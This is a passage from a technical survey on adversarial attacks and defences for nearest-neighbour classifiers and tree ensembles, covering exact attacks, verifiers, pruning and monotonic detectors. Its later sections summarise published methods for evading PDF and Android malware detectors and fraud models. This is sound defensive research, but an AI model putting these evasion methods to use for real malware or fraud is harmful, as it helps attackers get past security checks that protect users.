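The exact attack solves a small optimisation problem for each benign example xⱼ. With z as the attacker's input and δ as the change, the problem is to

minimise ½‖δ‖², subject to ‖z + δ − xⱼ‖² ≤ ‖z + δ − xᵢ‖² for every malicious example xᵢ.

The squared length of z + δ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves a linear condition:

δ·(xⱼ − xᵢ) ≥ cᵢ, where cᵢ = (‖z − xⱼ‖² − ‖z − xᵢ‖²)/2.

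For xⱼ = (2, 3), the two malicious examples give 2δ₁ ≥ 2 and 4δ₂ ≥ 4, the same conditions as before. Minimising a squared length under linear conditions is a convex quadratic program, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. The robustness radius is the length of the shortest change found across all the benign examples. The conditions for xⱼ leave out the other benign examples because a changed input that is nearest to one of those also evades the classifier.

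The attack does not need to construct the Voronoi cells, which would take time exponential in the number of features. A single-nearest-neighbour classifier is therefore much easier to analyse exactly than a tree ensemble, for which the same problem is NP-hard. For L1 and L∞ distances, the conditions stay the same and the problem becomes a linear program. In the example, the radius is 2 under L1 and 1 under L∞.

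### Skipping most of the programs

A training set of 60,000 digits in ten classes gives about 54,000 programs for each input. Wang and colleagues avoid solving most of them by using the dual problem, which gives lower bounds on the answer. For any multipliers λᵢ that are zero or more,

Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ − ½‖Σᵢ λᵢ(xⱼ − xᵢ)‖² ≤ ½‖δ‖²

for every change δ that satisfies the conditions. In the example, a multiplier of 0.5 on the first condition alone gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the change must have a length of at least 1. Adding a multiplier of 0.25 on the second condition raises the left side to 2 − 1 = 1. The bound then equals the exact distance, √2 ≈ 1.41.

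The best bound from a single multiplier is the distance from the input to one bisector:

(‖z − xⱼ‖² − ‖z − xᵢ‖²) / (2‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖).

This takes almost no time to calculate. The bisector between (−6, 0) and (0, 3) is 2.01 from the attacker's input. The attacker already has an evading input at a distance of 1.41, so they can skip the program for (−6, 0), which cannot find a closer one.

On the digits, this test left an average of 25.5 programs to solve for each input. When the search started with the nearest examples of other classes, only 2.5 were left, and the time per input fell from 37 to 8 seconds. The remaining programs are also easy to solve for their size, because the closest point usually lies on few bisectors. In a sample of programs with about 7,600 multipliers each, only about 50 per program were nonzero. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust one multiplier at a time, which was over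 60 times as fast as using general-purpose solvers.

The same bounds can verify an input without solving any program. For each benign example, the verifier takes the distance to the furthest bisector that the input would have to cross. The smallest of these distances is a lower bound on the radius. In the example, the distances for the two benign examples are 1 and 2.01, so no change shorter than 1 can flip the label.

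These are the average L2 distances for 100 digits, with pixels between 0 and 1 and the total time for all 100.

| Method | Average distance | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier (lower limit) | 1.370 | 102 s |
| Exact | 1.491 | 178 s |
| First ten programs only | 1.491 | 108 s |
| First program only | 1.530 | 44 s |
| Gradient attack on a smoothed classifier | 1.616 | 164 s |
| Straight line, best of ten | 1.755 | 512 s |
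| Straight line to the mean of another class | 4.561 | 41 s |

The smoothed classifier, from *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), lets every training example vote with a weight that falls exponentially with squared distance, so its output has a gradient. Solving just one program gave a closer evading input than the attack on the smoothed classifier, in about a quarter of the time.

Wang and colleagues also measured exact robust accuracy for an L∞ budget of 0.1. On the digits, the nearest-neighbour classifier was 96.6% accurate without an attack and 72.9% accurate under one, while a small convolutional network fell from 98.9% to 18.3%. On clothing images, the nearest-neighbour classifier was only 21.8% accurate under attack, slightly above the network's 18.2%. The network is a weak baseline, since Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted trees guarantee 87.5% accuracy on the digits for a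 budget three times as large. The nearest-neighbour classifier loses accuracy partly because it compares images by L2 distance. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 moves an image by an L2 distance of 2.8, almost twice the average radius.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers look far more robust when attacks are computed against another model. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), changes of up to 0.5 per pixel reduced a robustly trained network's accuracy on digits to 0%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier labelled 78% of the altered digits correctly. Those changes were chosen to fool the network, so 78% is only an upper limit on the nearest-neighbour classifier's robust accuracy.

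### Why more neighbours make the search harder

With k = 3, an attacker who wants a benign label needs at least two benign examples among the three nearest. In the four-point example, both benign examples must be closer to the changed input than at least one malicious example is. The nearest such point is about (−1.81, 1), at a distance of 2.07 instead of 1.41.

Each set of k training examples can have its own region, made up of the inputs for which those k are the nearest. With 2,000 training examples, there are about 1.3 billion sets of three and 2.7 × 10¹⁴ sets of five. Many of the regions are empty, but a full search has to rule them out. The number of conditions that define a region also grows with k, because each of the k examples must be closer to the input than each of the other n − k. For k = 5 and n = 2,000, that is 9,975 conditions per region.

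For larger k, Wang and colleagues' attack picks just enough examples from another class to form a majority of the k neighbours, then solves the optimization program that makes them the nearest to the input. Since a minority of the neighbours may still be malicious, the attack then drops the conditions for the few malicious examples that restrict the solution most.

Their verifier remains fast for larger k. For k = 3, each benign neighbour of an evading input must be closer than all but one of the malicious examples. The verifier therefore finds the second-largest bisector distance for each benign example. It then takes the second-smallest of these distances, because an evading input needs two benign neighbours. In the four-point example this gives 1.92, slightly below the true distance of 2.07.

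On a set of 0s and 8s, the gap between the two methods widened as k grew.

| k | Verifier (lower limit) | Attack (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.27 | 2.49 |
| 3 | 2.23 | 3.09 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 3.42 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 3.79 |

As k grows, the upper limit found by the attack rises, but the lower limit falls slightly. The rise therefore doesn't establish that using more neighbours makes the classifier more robust, because the attack could just as well be getting less effective.

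In 2024, Fassina, Ranzato and Zanella, whose work is cited in *Finite and Dynamic Stability Horizons for Nearest-Neighbor Future Structures* (2026), extended abstract interpretation, the technique behind the verifiers SAVer and Silva, to k-nearest-neighbour classifiers. The simplest way to analyse a whole set of inputs together is to calculate the range of their distances to each training example. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can change each distance by at most ε. In the four-point example, the nearest malicious example is 2.24 away and the nearest benign one 3.61, so for k = 1 their ranges do not overlap for budgets up to 0.68. The bisector bound of 1 is better because it accounts for the fact that a single change to the input rarely lengthens one distance and shortens another by the full ε.

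### Searching only the nearby regions

K-nearest-neighbour classifiers and decision trees both divide the input space into convex regions with flat faces. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) uses this to attack both kinds of model with one method. Its region-based attack finds the point closest to the input in each region with a different label, then keeps the closest of these points. The attack is exact if it searches every region, which is practical for k = 1 and for single trees. A large forest has too many combinations of leaves for a full search.

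The approximate version finds the training examples of other classes closest to the input and searches only the regions that contain them. Yang and colleagues searched 50 regions for 3-nearest-neighbour classifiers and 100 for random forests. They compared the attack with a straight-line attack and with the label-only attack from *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*. Some of the average L∞ distances follow, with features scaled to between 0 and 1 and the digits reduced to 25 features.

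| Dataset | k = 1, exact | k = 1, straight line | k = 1, labels only | k = 3, nearby regions | k = 3, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.130 |
| Forest cover | 0.066 | 0.130 | 0.199 | 0.108 | 0.200 |
| Digits, 1 against 7 | 0.070 | 0.161 | 0.251 | 0.097 | 0.221 |

Across nine datasets, the approximate attack came within 5% of the exact distance for k = 1, and for k = 3 it found closer evading inputs than any other attack tested. The label-only attack's distances were 1.4 to 4.8 times the exact ones. On random forests, the approximate attack found closer evading inputs than the label-only attack on only five of the nine datasets, so searching a few regions is much less reliable for random forests.

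### Following a gradient instead

Each region still requires solving a program with thousands of conditions, which is slow when there are many features. Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack smooths the vote by replacing the abrupt change from no vote to one vote with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The attack selects some training examples as guides and moves the input until enough guides from another class are within a threshold distance η, which stands in for the distance to the k-th neighbour.

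That version fixed η and the guides at the start, although both become outdated as the input moves. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, recalculate them at regular intervals and minimise

Σᵢ max(0, wᵢ(‖xᵢ − (z + δ)‖² − η²) + Δ) + c‖δ‖².

Here wᵢ is +1 for guides from another class and −1 for guides from the input's own class. A guide stops contributing once it is on the correct side of the threshold by a small gap Δ. The last term penalises large changes, and a binary search finds a suitable c. Because descent can get stuck, the attack also starts from several nearby training examples of other classes.

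They compared the attacks on 3s and 5s, using 1,000 training images of each digit and all 784 pixels. The table gives average L2 distances and running times.

| Attack | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All regions (exact) | 2.48 in 30 hours | not run | not run |
| Nearby regions | 2.48 in 2 hours | 2.99 in 11 hours | 3.25 in 44 hours |
| Gradient, 2019 | 3.43 in 1 minute | 3.91 in 1 minute | 3.98 in 1 minute |
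| Gradient, 2020 | 2.75 in 5 minutes | 2.97 in 5 minutes | 3.09 in 5 minutes |

For k = 1, the newer gradient attack's distances were 11% above the minimum. For k = 3 and k = 5, it found smaller distances than the region-based attack and took less than 1% of the running time. Much of the 30 hours was probably due to general-purpose solvers, since Wang and colleagues' solver handled 100 images in about three minutes with 30 times as many training examples. There is therefore little reason to use an approximate attack for k = 1.

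Two other methods are designed for larger k. In *AdvKNN*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) train a small neural network to imitate the classifier's output, including how the votes are divided, and follow the network's gradient. In *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2020) search outwards from the input, moving from each region to its neighbours until they reach one with another label. This search doesn't require guessing which regions are promising, but it is usually slower than the other attacks.

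Gradient attacks also work on classifiers that compare images by the internal features of a neural network. Sitawarin and Wagner tested three of these classifiers as defences in 2020, and none was more robust than a network trained on attacked images.

### What more data does to robustness

More training data normally makes a nearest-neighbour classifier more accurate, but it can make the classifier easier to evade. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) prove that if k stays fixed as the training set grows, the robustness radius shrinks to zero wherever the labels are noisy, meaning that the probability of each label given the input is strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that this probability changes smoothly with the input and that the data have a density.

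The proof relies on groups of k training examples that all have the wrong label. Suppose 10% of the examples in a mostly malicious region are benign, and k = 3. The probability that three neighbouring examples are all benign is 0.1³ = 0.001. If 5,000 separate groups of three lie within the attacker's budget, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one is entirely benign. The classifier labels an input benign if it is moved into the middle of such a group. As the training set grows, 5,000 groups of three fit into a smaller space around the input.

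If each label is wrong with a probability of 10%, the accuracy of a single-nearest-neighbour classifier approaches 1 − 2 · 0.1 · 0.9 = 82% as the training set grows, compared with 90% for the best possible classifier. But its robust accuracy approaches zero for every perturbation budget above zero.

A larger k averages out the noise. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that if k grows at least in proportion to √(dn log n), where n is the number of training examples and d the number of features, the classifier becomes robust wherever the Bayes-optimal rule is. That rule, the most accurate possible, gives every input its more probable label. With this many neighbours, the vote is close to the true label probabilities everywhere at once, so an attacker can't find a small area where it is misleading.

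The required k is impractically large. For 10,000 examples with 10 features, √(dn log n) is about 960. For 60,000 images of digits with 784 pixels each, it is about 22,700, but there are only about 6,000 images of each digit. The requirement also includes a constant factor. Accuracy alone needs a much smaller k, and Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri leave open whether robustness needs one this large.

The negative result depends on noise in the labels. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) proves that a single-nearest-neighbour classifier is robust when the labels have no noise. The proof concerns data that lie on a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space. According to *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), the Voronoi cells extend far at right angles to this surface, in the directions that evading inputs are thought to exploit.

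### When the classes are separated

*When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) studies r-separated data, in which inputs of different classes are always more than 2r apart. A boundary halfway between the classes is then more than r from every input, so a classifier with that boundary has a robust accuracy of 100% for a budget of r. The paper examines which learning methods find such a boundary once they have enough data.

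If the classes are more than 2r apart, the nearest-neighbour rule, even with k = 1, can withstand perturbations of nearly size r given enough training data. Suppose a test input has a training example of its own class within a distance γ. If an attacker moves the input by t, that example is at most γ + t away, while every example of the other class is still more than 2r − t away. The predicted label therefore cannot change as long as t is at most r − γ/2. As the training set grows, γ shrinks for almost every test input, so the guaranteed radius approaches r. This limit also holds for any k that grows more slowly than the number of training examples.

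It also covers kernel classifiers in which every training example votes with a weight that falls with distance, provided that the weights fall fast enough and the kernel gets narrower as data accumulate. A Gaussian kernel qualifies. A kernel whose weights stop falling beyond some distance may not, because distant examples can then outvote nearby ones. (These classifiers take a weighted vote and have no trained weights, unlike a kernel SVM.)

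Histogram classifiers can be evaded, even though they also reach the best possible accuracy with enough data. A histogram classifier divides the space into boxes, splits any box that contains too many examples and takes a majority vote in each. Suppose malicious inputs lie between 0 and 0.25 and benign ones between 0.5 and 1, so the data are r-separated for r = 0.1. The box from 0.25 to 0.5 never contains examples, and the classifier labels empty boxes benign by default. An attacker can move any malicious input above 0.15 into that box with a change of 0.1. If the classes are equally common, robust accuracy is 80% however much data the classifier has. A single nearest neighbour would place the boundary near 0.375 and classify every input correctly, even after such a change. Ordinary boosted trees have a similar weakness because they can also put a threshold at the edge of a gap instead of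 in the middle.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested single-nearest-neighbour and histogram classifiers on half-moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, with an L∞ budget of 0.1. As the training set grew, the robust accuracy of the nearest-neighbour classifier approached 100%, while the histogram's fell to about 50%. The histogram got worse because more data led to smaller boxes, which left more empty boxes near the examples.

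### Deleting the fewest examples

If the classes are not separated, a designer can separate the training examples by deleting some of them. Yang and colleagues call this adversarial pruning. It deletes as few examples as possible so that any two remaining examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, then trains the classifier on the rest.

For example, with one feature and r = 0.1, the malicious examples might be at 0.10, 0.25 and 0.45, and the benign ones at 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90. Three pairs of opposite class are too close: 0.10 with 0.20, 0.25 with 0.20, and 0.45 with 0.60. The program represents each example as a point in a graph and draws a line between the points of each such pair. It must then delete enough points to remove every line.

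With two classes, the smallest number of deletions equals the number of pairs in the largest matching, which Vos and Verwer also use to compute their upper bound on robust accuracy. Here the largest matching has two pairs, such as 0.10 with 0.20 and 0.45 with 0.60, so the program must delete two examples. It must delete the example at 0.20 and either the one at 0.45 or the one at 0.60.

| Training examples | Boundaries for k = 1 | Robustness radius at 0.25 |
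|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.15, 0.225 and 0.525 | 0.025 |
| Without 0.20 and 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.175 |
| Without 0.20 and 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.425 |

After pruning, every remaining example is at least r from the boundary, because the boundary is halfway to an example at least 2r away. But the pruned classifier mislabels both deleted examples, so pruning reduces accuracy where the classes overlap.

For n examples and m joined pairs, the matching takes time proportional to m√n. With three or more classes, finding the smallest set of examples to delete is NP-hard, but a simple greedy algorithm deletes at most twice as many as necessary.

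The choice between 0.45 and 0.60 is arbitrary, but it moves the boundary from 0.425 to 0.675. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri had already considered keeping the largest separated set and rejected it because the result can be unstable even with a lot of data. Their method first keeps every example whose label agrees with a large majority of its neighbours, provided the same holds for all the examples within r of it. It then adds as many other examples as it can while keeping the set separated.

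Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's method becomes robust where the Bayes-optimal rule is, but that rule may not be robust itself. Its robust accuracy is zero if the more probable label alternates so quickly that both labels occur within r of every input. A classifier that always gives the same answer would reach 50% in that case if the labels are equally common. Yang and colleagues therefore define their target, the r-optimal classifier, as the one with the highest robust accuracy for a budget of r. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that pruning followed by a nearest-neighbour rule approaches that accuracy for any budget slightly below r. This is compatible with the warning about instability, because different sets of remaining examples can lead to the same robust accuracy.

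### Gains and losses from pruning

Yang and colleagues pruned nine datasets with r = 0.3 in L∞ distance. The table gives some of their results for the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier. They measured accuracy on 200 test examples and the average radius on 100 that the classifier labelled correctly.

| Dataset | Examples deleted | Radius before | Radius after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
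| Breast cancer | 10 of 483 | 0.137 | 0.193 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Digits, 1 against 7 | 1,879 of 13,007 | 0.070 | 0.097 | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| T-shirts against shirts | 4,652 of 12,000 | 0.029 | 0.075 | 80.0% | 76.5% |
| Forest cover | 583 of 2,000 | 0.066 | 0.289 | 72.5% | 68.5% |
| Diabetes | 189 of 568 | 0.035 | 0.164 | 69.5% | 66.0% |
| Fourclass (artificial) | 209 of 662 | 0.090 | 0.278 | 100% | 75.0% |

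Pruning increased the radius on all nine datasets, by between 19% and 369%. It did better than Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's method on five of them and equally well on the other four. Adding attacked copies of the training examples, the usual defence for neural networks, reduced the radius on eight of the nine, probably because each copy lies close to examples of the other class and so brings the boundary closer to those examples.

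The largest increases are less impressive than they look. On the diabetes data, the pruned classifier's accuracy was 66.0%, the same as that of a classifier that gave every input in the test set the same label. Such a classifier cannot be evaded, and it would score as perfectly robust on this measure because the average radius covers only correctly labelled inputs. Robust accuracy would have counted the mislabelled inputs too. The breast cancer and digit results are more convincing, because the radius grew by about 40% with little or no loss of accuracy.

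Training on the pruned data also increased the average radius of other models, by 19% to 351% for single decision trees and by 4% to 259% for random forests. Pruning beat robust splitting on six of the nine datasets for single trees and on seven for forests. On the digits, however, robust splitting almost quadrupled the radius of a single tree, while pruning increased it by only 32%.

### Are real data separated, and how many examples are enough?

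Pruning deletes more examples when the training set is further from being separated. With r = 0.1, it deleted no breast cancer records, 3 of 13,007 digits and 1 of 12,000 images of dresses and sandals, so these classes are almost perfectly separated for small budgets. It deleted 4% of the T-shirts and shirts, 5% of the forest-cover records and 6% of the diabetes records, whose classes overlap even at this budget. With r = 0.3, it deleted more than 12% of the examples in every dataset except breast cancer and a set of Australian credit records.

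These counts probably underestimate the overlap, because a larger sample from the same source would contain more close pairs of opposite class. The image distances are measured on the 25 features left after compression, so r = 0.1 does not correspond to a change of 0.1 per pixel.

Separation helps a nearest-neighbour classifier only if test inputs have training examples of their own class nearby. If data with d features filled a cube with sides of length 1, guaranteeing an example within an L∞ distance of 0.1 of every test input would require at least 5^d examples, which is 25 for two features, about 10 million for ten and 3 × 10¹⁷ for 25. Real data usually vary in far fewer directions than they have features, and the number of directions, called the intrinsic dimension, matters more than the number of features. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* cites a proof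 by Amsaleg and co-authors that, under certain assumptions, the robustness of nearest neighbours is related to the intrinsic dimension.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's experiments show a similar effect of sample size. Their pruned classifier did better than an ordinary nearest neighbour on half-moons, with 2,000 examples and two features, and on measurements of abalone shells, with 500 examples and seven features. On 1s and 7s, with 2,000 examples and 784 features, it was slightly less accurate than the ordinary classifier under small attacks and better only under large ones. The attacks can miss the closest evading input, so the accuracies under attack are upper limits.

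## Do attacks on feature vectors survive as real emails, files and table records?

Most of the attacks described so far produce a list of numbers, but a spammer has to send an email and a malware author a working file. Researchers call the set of possible lists the feature space and the set of real objects the problem space. A feature mapping φ turns each object z into its feature vector, x = φ(z). An attacker who has computed an evading vector x + δ must still find an object that has those features and does what the original did.

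The feature map φ usually cannot be inverted. Two emails with the same words in a different order can have the same vector, and some vectors correspond to no real object. Biggio and colleagues partly accounted for this in their gradient attack on PDF detectors by only adding keywords, but they changed the feature vectors without building the corresponding files.

### Features that change together

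In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) built actual PDF files to test PDFrate, an online service that scored PDFs with a random forest. In one example, they used gradient descent to compute an evading feature vector, then produced a file as close to it as they could.

| Feature | Original file | Computed vector | File produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size in bytes | 2,726 | −426,760 | 26,782 |
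| Length of the author's name | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Number of objects | 14 | 922 | 922 |
| Number of data streams | 1 | 169 | 85 |
| JavaScript keywords | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The vector gives the file a negative size, which is impossible. It also gives the author's name a total of 0 characters, although its separate counts of letters, digits and other symbols add up to 11. The JavaScript count stayed at 3 because the program could add JavaScript keywords but not remove them.

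*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, by Pierazzi and colleagues, calls the unplanned changes side-effect features. If the attacker wants the change δ and the side effects are η, the finished object z′ has the features

φ(z′) = x + δ + η.

Suppose a malicious app scores 3 on a linear detector, and the attacker adds code with two benign features whose weights are −2 and −1.5. The score should fall to −0.5. But if the code also needs a web address and a permission with weights of 0.4 and 0.3, the real score is 0.2, which is still positive, so the detector blocks the app. If the attacker had aimed for −1, the same side effects would have raised the score only to −0.3, and the app would have evaded detection.

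Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that an attack on real objects has to specify:

- the changes the attacker is able to make, such as adding code but not removing it
- the behaviour that must survive, and how to test for it
- what makes the result look genuine to a person who inspects it
- the automatic clean-up it must withstand, such as the removal of unused code

There is a proof that a real object, such as an email or file, can evade a classifier only if an evading vector exists within the same limits on the features. If a verifier rules out every such vector, it also rules out every real attack within those limits. However, most of the guarantees in earlier sections cover only changes up to a budget ε, and a file can change by much more than that and still work. An evading vector is enough to show that a real attack exists only if the attacker can produce every permitted vector,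 as with an image whose pixels can all change independently.

### Tests on PDF detectors

Šrndić and Laskov started with 100 malicious PDFs from PDFrate's training set. All but three scored 100%, meaning that every tree classified them as malicious. PDFrate used 202 features, of which its designers had described 135. The attackers could set 35 of these freely and increase another 33.

One attack copied the features of benign files, and the other used gradient descent on a surrogate SVM. The median score fell to between 28% and 42%, depending on the attack and what the attacker knew. With a threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of the files would have got through in five of the six tests. Knowing the features mattered most. An attacker who knew only the features could reduce the median to about 33%, and also knowing the training data and the learning algorithm lowered it only to about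 28%. Šrndić and Laskov concede that a defender who knew what to look for could easily spot their changes.

Tests on feature vectors misled PDFrate's designers. They simulated an attacker who gives the most informative features typical benign values, and this severely reduced accuracy. When Šrndić and Laskov turned the altered vectors into files, the attack had little effect, because the program could change only five of the ten most informative features and each change also altered other features. The designers defended PDFrate by retraining it on examples of the expected attack. This worked against that attack, but accuracy fell below 10% against files that imitated benign ones.

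In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) modified files directly, without computing a vector first. Their program makes random changes to a file, runs each version in an isolated virtual machine to check that it still behaves maliciously, and continues from the versions that the detector scores as most benign. It needs the detector's scores but not its parameters. They tested it on a copy of PDFrate and on Hidost, an RBF SVM whose features record which of 6,087 structural elements a file contains.

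For both detectors, the search found a version of each of the 500 malicious files that evaded detection. On one desktop computer, this took less than six days for PDFrate and about two for Hidost. Hidost's designers had considered it robust because the strongest imitation attack they could devise raised the number of missed files only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. That attack only added content, whereas 73% of the 2,859 evading files that the search found for Hidost involved removing something, which earlier studies had assumed would break the file.

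The 500 files came from a collection of 10,980. The others were left out mainly because they showed no suitable behaviour in the test environment. The result for Hidost also needs correcting, because Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, found an error in how the attack program computed the detector's features. After the error was fixed, the search succeeded on 84 of 100 test files against an SVM of the same design.

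Both detectors had learned habits of malware writers that had little to do with the harm a file does. For example, most malicious files in the training data contained no fonts because their writers had not bothered to include text. Xu and colleagues also found that the versions made to evade Hidost evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 files, although they were made without access to PDFrate, while versions made to evade PDFrate evaded Hidost for only two files. Hiding a detector's scores would therefore hinder the search but might not stop an attacker who can practise on a different detector.

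### More changed features, but hardly more effort

Pierazzi and colleagues tested Drebin, a linear SVM that detects Android malware, and the version of it with bounded weights. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious. The attacker had complete knowledge of the detector, copied pieces of code from benign apps into malicious ones, and made sure the added code never ran. Each piece could add at most one permission, and it could not be one that Android classes as dangerous.

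| | Ordinary SVM | SVM with bounded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious test apps detected before the attack | 5,330 of 5,952 | 4,108 of 5,952 |
| Altered apps that evaded detection | 100% | 100% |

The success rates exclude apps that the attack could not process because the code-analysis tool failed. The researchers installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, which can reveal serious damage but does not test every function.

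Bounding the SVM's weights forced the attacker to change more features. But one piece of copied code can change many features at once, and the apps altered to evade the bounded SVM differed little in size and complexity from those altered to evade the unbounded one. Adding the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps. The bounded SVM had looked much more robust when judged by the number of changed features, but that number therefore overstated the work an attacker has to do.

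### Words that can stand in for each other

In email, the easiest change is often a substitution. If "cheap" has a weight of 1.2 and a misspelling of it is not in the filter's vocabulary, the spammer can lower the score by 1.2 with almost no effort by changing one letter. Li and Vorobeychik studied substitutions of synonyms and of similar-looking letters in 2014.

A filter could treat interchangeable words as one feature, so that swapping them leaves the vector unchanged. This loses some accuracy if the words indicate different things, for instance if "cheap" is typical of spam and "affordable" of ordinary business mail. It also protects only against substitutes the designer has listed. Li and Vorobeychik propose a simple heuristic against substitution. They also propose a mixed-integer program that chooses the features and weights together, balancing the risk of overfitting against the weakness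 of filters that count too few words.

### Features the attacker has to keep

Tong and colleagues tested whether training a detector against altered vectors protects it from altered files. They used four SVMs with RBF kernels, two based on the structure of a PDF and two on PDFrate's documented features, one taking them as numbers and the other as yes-or-no values. They hardened each SVM by repeatedly adding evading vectors to its training data, then ran Xu and colleagues' search on 100 malicious files. The table shows the share of files for which the search failed.

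| Detector | No hardening | Trained on altered vectors | Same, with some features fixed | Trained on altered files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure, 6,087 features | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Structure, 961 features | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFrate features, numbers | 2% | 100% | not applicable | 96% |
| PDFrate features, yes or no | 100% | 100% | 100% | not needed |

Feature-space training was enough for PDFrate's features but not for the structural ones. For the remedy shown in the fourth column, Tong and colleagues identified "conserved features", which an attacker cannot change in isolation without breaking the attack, and kept the simulated attacker from changing them. Only eight of the 6,087 structural features and seven of the 961 were conserved.

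Holding the conserved features fixed makes the training examples more realistic. Otherwise the simulated attacker can delete the part of a file that does the harm, and the detector is trained to label the harmless remainder as malicious. Ordinary feature selection does not reliably find the conserved features, because some also occur in benign files. Only three of the eight structural features selected by a sparse linear SVM were conserved.

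Hardening reduced accuracy mainly at settings that allowed very few false alarms. After training on altered vectors, both structural detectors kept an area under the ROC curve above 99% on unaltered files, but the 961-feature detector caught noticeably fewer malicious files when its false-positive rate was below 1%. With the conserved features fixed, the area was above 99.9% for the larger detector and about 99.8% for the smaller. A detector that used only the eight conserved features withstood the search completely but was much less accurate on unaltered files.

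Detectors trained on real altered files were highly robust to the search that had produced those files, but often not to other attacks. Most of them caught none of the examples altered by MalGAN, a neural network that learns which features to add, whereas detectors trained on vectors with the conserved features fixed caught them all. MalGAN changes vectors rather than files, but Tong and colleagues argue that its additions would be easy to make in a file. Another attack hid malicious code in benign PDFs, partly in structural elements that the detectors did not record. It got a considerable share of files past even the hardened structural detectors, because training cannot help a detector catch a change that does not alter its features.

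### Detectors whose suspicion can only rise

A monotonic classifier rules out a whole type of attack. Its score never falls when a feature rises:

if x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every feature i, then g(x′) ≥ g(x).

A linear classifier is monotonic if none of its weights is negative, and a tree ensemble is monotonic if raising a feature never lowers the total. An attacker who can only add features then cannot turn a malicious label into a benign one, however many they add. Unlike the guarantees for an attack budget, this guarantee holds for changes of any size.

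The drawback is that the detector can no longer use benign features as evidence that a file is harmless. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) trained and tested such a detector on more than a million Windows programs. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 62% of malicious programs, a drop of about 13% compared with an ordinary classifier that could use any feature. Pierazzi and colleagues add that choosing suitable features takes considerable manual work.

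Adding content to a file does not raise every feature, so designers have to choose features carefully. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, inserting pages into a PDF increased the number of objects from 11 to 230 but lowered their average length from 3,235 to 2,157 bytes. A classifier that is monotonic in average length could therefore give a file a lower maliciousness score as the file grows. Counts of items in a file are safer features than averages, ratios or positions.

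*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applies the idea to logs of what a program does while it runs. Each new line can only raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious, so an attacker cannot lower it by adding harmless activity. This also suits detection on a user's computer, because the detector never has to wait for the rest of the log before stopping a program.

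The guarantee does not cover removal. Microsoft, which credits Incer and colleagues when explaining monotonic malware models, points out that an attacker can still evade such a model by removing malicious features. Most of the files that Xu and colleagues found to evade Hidost involved removals. An attacker might also start from a benign app and add a small piece of malicious code. The score would rise, but perhaps not enough to cross the threshold. Pierazzi and colleagues left this attack for future work.

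### Credit and fraud records

A loan application or card payment is already a row of numbers and categories, but an attacker often can't change one column alone because the columns depend on each other. Suppose an applicant earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,600 towards debts, which gives a debt-to-income ratio of 0.40. An attack that changes only the ratio to 0.30 produces a record that no applicant could have. To reach 0.30, the applicant would have to cut the payments to $1,200 or raise the income to about $5,333, and either change may affect the classifier's score in other ways.

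Such rules can only reduce the attacker's options. A verifier that ignores them still gives a correct lower limit on the distance to the closest evading input, but the success rate of an attack that ignores them may include impossible records. In the earlier two-tree example, the closest evading input to (0.8, 0.4) was (0.7, 0.65), at an L2 distance of 0.27. If valid records had to satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.3, that input would be impossible, and the closest valid one would be (0.65, 0.65), at a distance of 0.29.

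Exact attacks on tree ensembles can include rules such as "open accounts cannot exceed total accounts". The attacker can extend the mixed-integer program with a continuous variable for each feature's new value, linked to the threshold tests, and write the rule as a linear constraint on these variables. A ratio of two changeable columns is harder to include because it is not linear.

Some columns also cost an attacker more to change than others, which an Lp distance does not reflect. A fraudster who lowers a payment from $2,000 to $400 to avoid suspicion gives up $1,600, whereas waiting an hour may cost nothing. An evading record is worth sending only if the gain exceeds the cost of the changes, as in Dalvi and colleagues' spam game. TREANT and later cost-aware trees account for these differences during training, but the designer has to supply the costs.

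Recent comparisons often use simpler limits. In their 2025 test of robust trees on payment fraud, Gerlach and colleagues let every feature change by up to 0.00015 of its range. If payments ranged up to $10 million, an attacker could change the amount by $1,500 but could never flip a yes-or-no column, even one that a fraudster controls completely. Like the network-traffic results in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, these results measure robustness to changes in the vector. The success rate of a fraudster who has to submit a consistent record may be very different.

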